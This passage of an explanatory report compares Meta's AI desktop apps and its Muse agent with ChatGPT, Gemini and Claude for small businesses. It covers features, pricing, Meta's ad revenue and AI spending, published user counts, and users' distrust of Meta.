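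### Claude

Anthropic's Claude app runs on Mac and Windows, and by August it could control the computer on both, Thurrott (2026) reported. Google's version works only on Macs.

Claude has been able to make spreadsheets, slides and documents since September 2025. It also connects to many other services, including Meta's ads server. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code, its tool for programmers, a feature called Routines that repeats jobs automatically. A small-business owner is less likely to find that feature than Meta's scheduled tasks, which have their own section in the app's sidebar.

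### The desktop apps side by side

Each month in the table is when the company released or announced a feature, or when someone last described it. Dates without a year are in 2026.

| | Meta AI Mac app at launch | Meta's two Mac apps in December | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | macOS 15 or later (Aug) | Mac; Windows version of Muse announced (Oct) | Mac and Windows (Jul), Linux preview (Aug) | Mac and Windows (Dec) | Mac and Windows (Aug) |
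| Reading the screen | One shared window (Aug) | Shared windows in Meta AI (Aug); Muse reads files and email (Sep) | Yes, through computer control (Aug) | Shared screen or window (Dec) | Yes, through computer control (Aug) |
| Computer control | None (Aug) | Announced for Muse (Sep) | Yes (Aug) | Mac only, paid plans, US (Nov) | Mac and Windows (Aug) |
| Dictation into any app | Yes (Aug) | Yes, in Meta AI (Sep) | None found; voice mode in ChatGPT (Jul) | Yes, on Mac (Dec) | None found (Dec) |
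| Connectors | Facebook, Instagram, Meta ads, Google Workspace (Aug) | Also Shopify, QuickBooks and others, through Muse (Sep) | Many apps (Jul), Meta ads (Apr) | Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar (Dec) | Many apps, Meta ads (Apr) |
| Scheduled tasks | Reports and reminders (Aug) | The same, plus longer jobs in Muse (Sep) | Yes (Jul) | Yes, in Spark (2026) | Routines in Claude Code (Apr) |
| Making documents | Documents, slides, spreadsheets (Aug) | The same (Aug) | Documents, slides, spreadsheets, web apps (Jul) | Google Docs and Sheets (Dec) | Documents, slides, spreadsheets (Sep 2025) |

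The Claude column is the oldest, and Anthropic may have added to it since August.

Meta's August app trailed ChatGPT and Claude mainly in what it could do in other programs. It matched Gemini on window sharing and needed less setup than any of the three rivals to analyse posts and ads. Muse closes much of the gap, and Meta announced computer control for it two months before Google released its own. A business comparing Meta's desktop tools with ChatGPT today should look at Muse, because reviews of the August app are out of date on what Meta's tools can do in other programs.

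Windows remains the biggest gap, because most of the world's desktop computers run it. Besides the planned Muse app, Meta confirmed in August that it was working on a Windows version of the Meta AI app but gave no date, Thurrott reported. Until that version arrives, businesses with Windows PCs get neither window sharing nor Meta's dictation.

### Who pays for each app

The companies started with different customers. Meta earns its money from advertisers, including millions of small ones, and built its business tools around their posts and ads.

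Google sells Gmail, Docs and storage to companies through Workspace subscriptions. In April, Google (2026) offered the Gemini Mac app to all Workspace business and education customers and turned it on by default for organisations that already used Gemini, though administrators can switch it off. A bakery with five staff on Workspace could therefore get a desktop assistant and one place to control it without signing a new contract. Muse, in contrast, has no shared team licence.

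OpenAI and Anthropic depend more than Meta does on people and companies that pay for the AI itself. Programmers were among their most eager customers, which helps explain why both have strong tools for working with files and controlling a computer. But OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Google, like Meta, makes most of its money from ads.

These differences affect which advice would benefit each company. If the bakery pays Anthropic $20 a month, Anthropic earns the same whether the bakery spends $500 or nothing on Instagram ads, while Meta earns more if the bakery spends more. Google would gain if Gemini recommended moving the money to Google Ads, so the bakery would still face a conflict of interest if it switched from Meta AI to Gemini.

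### What the apps cost

The free versions include more than the list of paid plans suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reported that people with free accounts could use ChatGPT Work through the desktop app. Meta AI is free too, but it is fairer to compare ChatGPT Work with Muse, which has a free version and can carry out a job.

| Product | Free version | Lower paid plans, per month | Higher plan, per month |
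|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Yes, with limits | Meta One Core, $7.99; Premium, $19.99 | None for personal users |
| Muse | Yes | Power, $20 | Maximum, $100 |
| ChatGPT | Yes, including Work on the desktop | Plus, about $20 | $100 |
| Gemini | Yes, with limits | AI Plus, $7.99; AI Pro, $19.99 | AI Ultra, $99.99 |
| Claude | Yes, with limits | Pro, $20 in early 2026 | Max, from $100 in early 2026 |

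Google's top plan cost $249.99 in April, and PPC Land later reported a price of $99.99. Four of the five products now have a plan at about $20 and another at about $100, so businesses have little reason to choose between them on price. Usage limits matter more, but companies rarely state them in a way buyers can compare, and a "task" can take anywhere from one step to fifty.

tbreak reported that Meta expects most people to stay on Muse's free version. A meter in the app warns users before they have to pay, which is useful because a long job can use far more computing power than a chat.

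Meta One is harder to judge. Meta began offering it in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, where it planned to cap free users' image generation, video creation and extended reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time*. Meta called the cheaper plan Plus at the time, but EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* lists it as Core, at the same $7.99.

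In late November, Meta said Meta One was still in limited testing. In its description of the two personal plans, Meta promises more images and videos and extras such as custom app icons, but it doesn't mention more questions about a business's accounts or more scheduled reports. A bakery that hits a limit on those may want to check before paying whether a subscription would raise it. The owner may also need a phone to subscribe, because Meta didn't yet offer sign-up on the web.

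Meta sells four more plans to businesses and creators. The cheapest, Meta One Essential, costs $14.99 a month, according to The Keyword. It includes a verified badge, more replies from Meta's customer service agent and more use of Facebook's creator assistant. The next plan up, Advanced, lets the user compare an Instagram profile with similar ones and export its statistics to a spreadsheet. Meta AI offers free versions of both features, so it makes sense for a business owner to try those first. Advanced also includes one chat a month with a human support agent. For a bakery whose account Meta has disabled, that chat may be worth more than the extra AI.

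### Advertising income and AI spending

Meta can afford to give Meta AI away because it makes nearly all its money from ads. In the third quarter of 2026, ads brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue, or about 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Everything else, including headsets and subscriptions, brought in $1.54 billion.

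A free assistant that makes ads slightly more attractive could be worth more to Meta than a successful subscription. If Meta AI's advice led advertisers to spend 1% more, Meta would collect about $630 million more a quarter, or $2.5 billion a year. To earn as much from Muse's $20 plan, it would need about 10.5 million paying subscribers. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Meta AI increases ad spending, but the potential revenue explains why the company would give advertisers its August tools for free.

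Meta's ad income doesn't cover everything it wants to build. The company spent $34.91 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the quarter, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). It expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026 as a whole. Free cash flow, the money left after such spending, fell to minus $2.12 billion. Operating profit fell by 37%, largely because of a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, and the drop had little to do with AI.

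Subscriptions would cover little of Meta's spending. If 10 million people paid $20 a month for Muse, Meta would receive $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of what it plans to invest in 2026. This comparison is a little harsh, since data centres last for years and also run the systems that choose ads. Still, The Decoder's *Meta One* suggested that Meta introduced paid plans partly to justify its AI spending to investors, and MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) described the small-business tools as another attempt to find new revenue.

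On 21 October, Zuckerberg forecast that Muse would eventually earn more per user than Meta's apps do, as Bell reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). Syzov's (Сизов) Ukrainian article *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026) quoted his figure for the apps as a few hundred dollars per user a year. That can't be a worldwide average, because Meta's quarterly revenue divided by its 3.64 billion daily users is about $18, or $71 a year. Zuckerberg was probably talking about richer markets such as the United States and Canada, where Muse was available at the time.

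A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, which is in the right range, but Meta expects most users to pay nothing and plans to earn money from them by keeping a percentage of their purchases. At a hypothetical 2%, a free user would have to spend $12,000 a year through Muse to bring in as much as a subscriber. Zuckerberg reported that some buyers' purchases averaged more than $200, but at $200 each, a user would have to make one about every six days.

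Meta may charge more than 2%, or find many more subscribers than it expects. If it does neither, it will come under pressure to earn money from free users in another way. Advertising is the business it knows best, so its promise to keep ads out of Muse would then be harder to keep. Muse is also expensive to run, although Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient.

### How many people use Muse and Meta AI

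The published figures for Muse range from 500,000 to more than 10 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | People who used Muse in its first week |
| "Millions" | People who had ever tried Muse by 23 September, according to Zuckerberg |
| More than 3 million | People who gave Muse at least one prompt a week |
| More than 4 million | People who used Muse in any way at least once a week |
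| More than 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set up an account by 21 October |
| About 25% | Share of people who had created a Muse and used it daily, according to Zuckerberg in October |

The Information, a technology news site, reported the first-week figure a day before Zuckerberg said at Connect that "millions" had tried Muse. The two figures don't conflict, because Zuckerberg spoke on the sixteenth day and counted everyone who had ever tried the agent, including people who had already stopped.

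The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* relied on Meta's internal data and appeared some weeks after the launch. Its two weekly figures differ by about a million users, who didn't give Muse a prompt that week. Some of them may have read a message from Muse or approved something it had already started, which is normal for an agent that works unprompted.

The 10 million figure, from CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), is the largest but also the least informative, because setting up an account takes minutes. If a quarter of those people used Muse daily, it had about 2.5 million daily users in October. That is a good start for a six-week-old product available in two countries, but it amounts to about one person for every 1,450 who use Meta's apps each day.

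*Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* compared Muse's first week with that of Threads, Meta's rival to X, which reached 100 million users in five days. The comparison is unfair to Muse because Threads launched in many more countries and let people sign up with their Instagram accounts. Threads is more useful as a warning that early sign-ups may not last, since it lost more than half its users within weeks of its 2023 launch, although it later recovered.

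None of these figures counts businesses. Meta doesn't appear to have reported how many Muse users run a business, or how many have connected a shop or an ad account. There also seems to be no public figure for downloads or regular use of the Meta AI Mac app. Meta may not have published one because the numbers are low, or because it didn't want to draw attention to the older app after Muse came out.

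The best figures for Meta AI as a whole come from an EMARKETER survey. Nine in ten US internet users had heard of the assistant, but only 28.3% had tried it, even though Meta had put it inside apps that many of them open every day.

### How Mac users reacted

Early comments from Mac users were mostly hostile. In the second most popular reply to the launch story on MacRumors, with 46 votes, a reader joked that installing the app would lead "straight to Palantir jail", referring to a company that sells data analysis software to governments. Another reader, whose comment got 40 votes, called Meta a cancer. In one of the most popular comments, a reader only wanted a way to hide articles about AI.

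A few dozen votes on an Apple news site are poor evidence of what small businesses will do. People who comment there probably care more about privacy than the average small-business owner, and those who planned to try the app had less reason to comment. The comments do show that Meta had little goodwill among enthusiasts, who often recommend software to others.

In *Meta AI lanza su app para Mac con una función*, Miranda (2026) advised against giving Meta permission to read the screen and thought that people without a Facebook or Instagram business would get less from the app than from Claude or ChatGPT. Thurrott wondered whether users would trust Meta to control their computers if it ever asked to.

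Google faces that question too. AppleInsider's *Gemini can now control Mac apps, but you still shouldn't let it* (2026) argued that the security risks of Google's version are serious enough to make using it a bad idea. So some of the distrust is about computer control itself, and Meta would face it even with a better reputation.

### Whether Meta's reach will win small businesses

The case for Meta starts with the 250 million small businesses that already use its apps. Many open Instagram several times a day. Meta can show them a new tool without paying for ads, while OpenAI has to persuade them to visit another website. Bowling (2026), in *Meta Launches Small Business AI*, described the offer as free or cheap AI that owners can use without hiring an agency or learning new software. Gamble, in *Meta Launches Desktop App for Meta AI Among New Updates*, thought the account connections would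 help creators act on their statistics faster.

Meta's own record weakens this argument. Fewer than a third of the Americans who had heard of Meta AI had tried it, so Meta's reach made people aware of the product far more easily than it got them to use it. That reach is also mostly on phones, and a baker who posts from an iPhone may not own a Mac or ever see the Mac app.

Muse is better evidence for Meta. Ten million people set up accounts in six weeks, which few companies without Meta's audience could hope for, and the agent does something that Meta AI didn't. Meta's reach may help much more when the product is worth telling people about. The figures so far come from the weeks when curiosity was highest, so they don't show whether those people will still be using Muse in a year.

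Meta's late arrival looks like the weakest reason to expect it to fail. Google's Mac app was only four months older than Meta's, and Google added computer control seven months after OpenAI. Features in this market are easy to copy, and a small business such as a bakery can switch assistants in an afternoon. Switching gets harder once an assistant holds months of instructions, scheduled reports and connected accounts, so Meta may have lost some of the most committed users by arriving late. But most small businesses haven't yet built up that much with any assistant.

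Meta may also have had weaker models. In its October results, Meta (2026) called a new model, Muse Wonder, its "first frontier model", which implies that its earlier models, including those available when the Mac app came out, were not among the best. The difference may not matter for a caption or a summary of last week's posts, but it matters more when an agent has to complete twenty steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time, but at 97% per step that falls to about 54%.

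Distrust is harder for Meta to fix, since a software update won't give it a good reputation. But the early evidence doesn't suggest that distrust stops everyone. Zuckerberg reported that many people had connected their email and calendars to Muse. He also said that Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, had never seen so much activity through its connector on any other service. He took this as a sign that users trust Muse's security, but it shows only that the people who signed up were willing to connect their accounts. It doesn't include those who distrust Meta most, because they never signed up.

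Distrust could also limit what people use Meta's tools for, even if they still sign up. A bakery might let Meta AI read its Instagram statistics, which Meta already has, but use ChatGPT or Claude for its accounts and customer emails. Meta would then get the work of analysing posts and ads, where its data gives it an advantage, but not the wider office work it launched the Mac app to get. That seems the most likely result for cautious businesses, at least until Meta releases the version of Muse that it can't look inside.
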